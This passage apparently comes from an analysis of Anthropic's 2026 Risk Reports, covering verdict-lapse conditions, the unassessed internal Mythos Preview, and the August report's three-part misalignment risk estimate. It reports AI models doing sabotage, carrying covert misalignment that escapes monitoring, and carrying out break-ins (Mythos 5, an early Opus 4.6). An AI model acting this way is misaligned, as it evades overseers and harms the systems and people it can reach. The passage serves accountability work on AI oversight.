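METR thought the list should also include the condition that no major AI developer other than Anthropic uses a Claude model at scale. Anthropic had included this condition in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 but dropped it for Opus 4.6. METR reasoned that another developer might have weaker safeguards and so give a model better opportunities for sabotage. The omission became more relevant in April, when the first companies to receive Mythos Preview included some that develop their own models.

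In April, Anthropic replaced the list with a general statement that contains no specific observations, although its heading is "Observations that could change our risk assessment". Anthropic warned that many findings could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, and said it was likely to repeat the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change its overall rating.

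The general statement is more flexible, and Anthropic may have thought a detailed list pointless when each new model was likely to break it. But the general statement also leaves the company as the only judge of when its verdict no longer holds. With February's list, an outsider could at least ask whether a particular event had happened. thezvi wants AI companies to honour thresholds they set in advance, even when they later think a case should not count, because a company rushing to release a model will be tempted to find excuses. He expects companies to change or get round an inconvenient threshold, but also to respond to an obvious danger that falls just short of one.

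### The events of 24 February

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day, Anthropic published the February Risk Report and made the first version of Mythos Preview available for internal use. The report did not assess Mythos Preview. It described Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most.

Some readers asked whether the company had broken its new policy on the first day. The policy required a Risk Report to cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only when Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Critics argued that Mythos Preview plainly could. They also noted that Anthropic had introduced the 24-hour review because of the large gains it saw during training, which they took as a sign that the company already knew the model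 was unusual.

The wording gives Anthropic a defence, because the duty depends on Anthropic's own determination, which it may not have made by that date. One reader also doubted that Anthropic had timed the release to avoid the rule. Waiting until 25 February would have been safer for that purpose, since the published dates don't show whether the report or the model came first.

The evidence does not establish a breach, but the result was unsatisfactory. Readers of the February report had reason to think it covered the most powerful model in use inside Anthropic. For the next six weeks, staff used a much more capable model that the report did not mention. The purpose of covering internal models is to inform people about risks they cannot see for themselves.

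The August report explicitly covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication. A cut-off date makes clear which models a report must include, but it does not solve the underlying problem because, as thezvi observed, a month is a long time in this field.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next full Risk Report on 14 August. The report renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" but kept the central statement of it from April. It also raised the risk rating to "low".

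The report describes two internal models, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios reported that staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

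The size of Model 2's advance depends on the measure. On one index of general ability, it scored only 1.5 points above its predecessors, which thezvi equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspected that the index understates the model's general ability because Anthropic built it for internal tasks. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, since its most concrete tests no longer detect gains in ability. This makes any rule about when a verdict lapses harder to apply, because the company may not be able to measure the change that should cause the verdict to lapse.

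The August report also has a more formal version of the combination rule. It divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some situations. For each part, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

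Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment and is reassured about each for a different reason. Known misalignment certainly occurs, but the company expects it to cause little catastrophic harm. It considers severe and widespread misalignment very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that its safeguards would limit the harm if such misalignment existed. It expects misalignment that appears only in particular situations to cause little harm and thinks it has a good chance of preventing that harm, but is less confident in these judgments.

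thezvi accepts most of these conclusions for present models but finds several of the arguments weak. He disputes the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment. If such misalignment existed, he argues, it would already have escaped notice, so Anthropic's picture of its models would be badly wrong and its safeguards would probably be failing too. This is the same problem as using one set of tests to support both halves of the April estimate. The August report concedes much of it: if models turned out to have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail.

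According to thezvi, the detailed claims still pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" mainly because it had become less certain of those claims. Anthropic gave the same reason in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and linked it to the cybersecurity incidents. thezvi agreed with the higher rating. He also noted that Anthropic had rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", so the overall rating could not be lower.

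| Document | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April update | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| System card for Opus 5 | Opus 5, by comparison with Fable 5 | Very low |
| August Risk Report | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| System card for Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Rating a new model by comparing it with an old one saves work, but it can carry over an error in the old rating, as the third row shows. Anthropic rated Opus 5 "very low" partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying traits. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, as Anthropic explained when it released them, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the break-in that worried the company most.

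A verdict can also fail without any new model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. The February report therefore rated that risk while one of the safeguards had a large gap. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered only in August, is a similar case.

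February's list included some discoveries of this kind, such as new security weaknesses and an already audited model unexpectedly doing something flagrantly misaligned. The April statement refers to "findings" in general but mentions only later models and new training runs. The reason for August's higher rating also applies to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had assessed it with much the same monitoring and alignment tests.

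Under the policy's schedule of three to six months, the next full Risk Report is due by the middle of February 2027.
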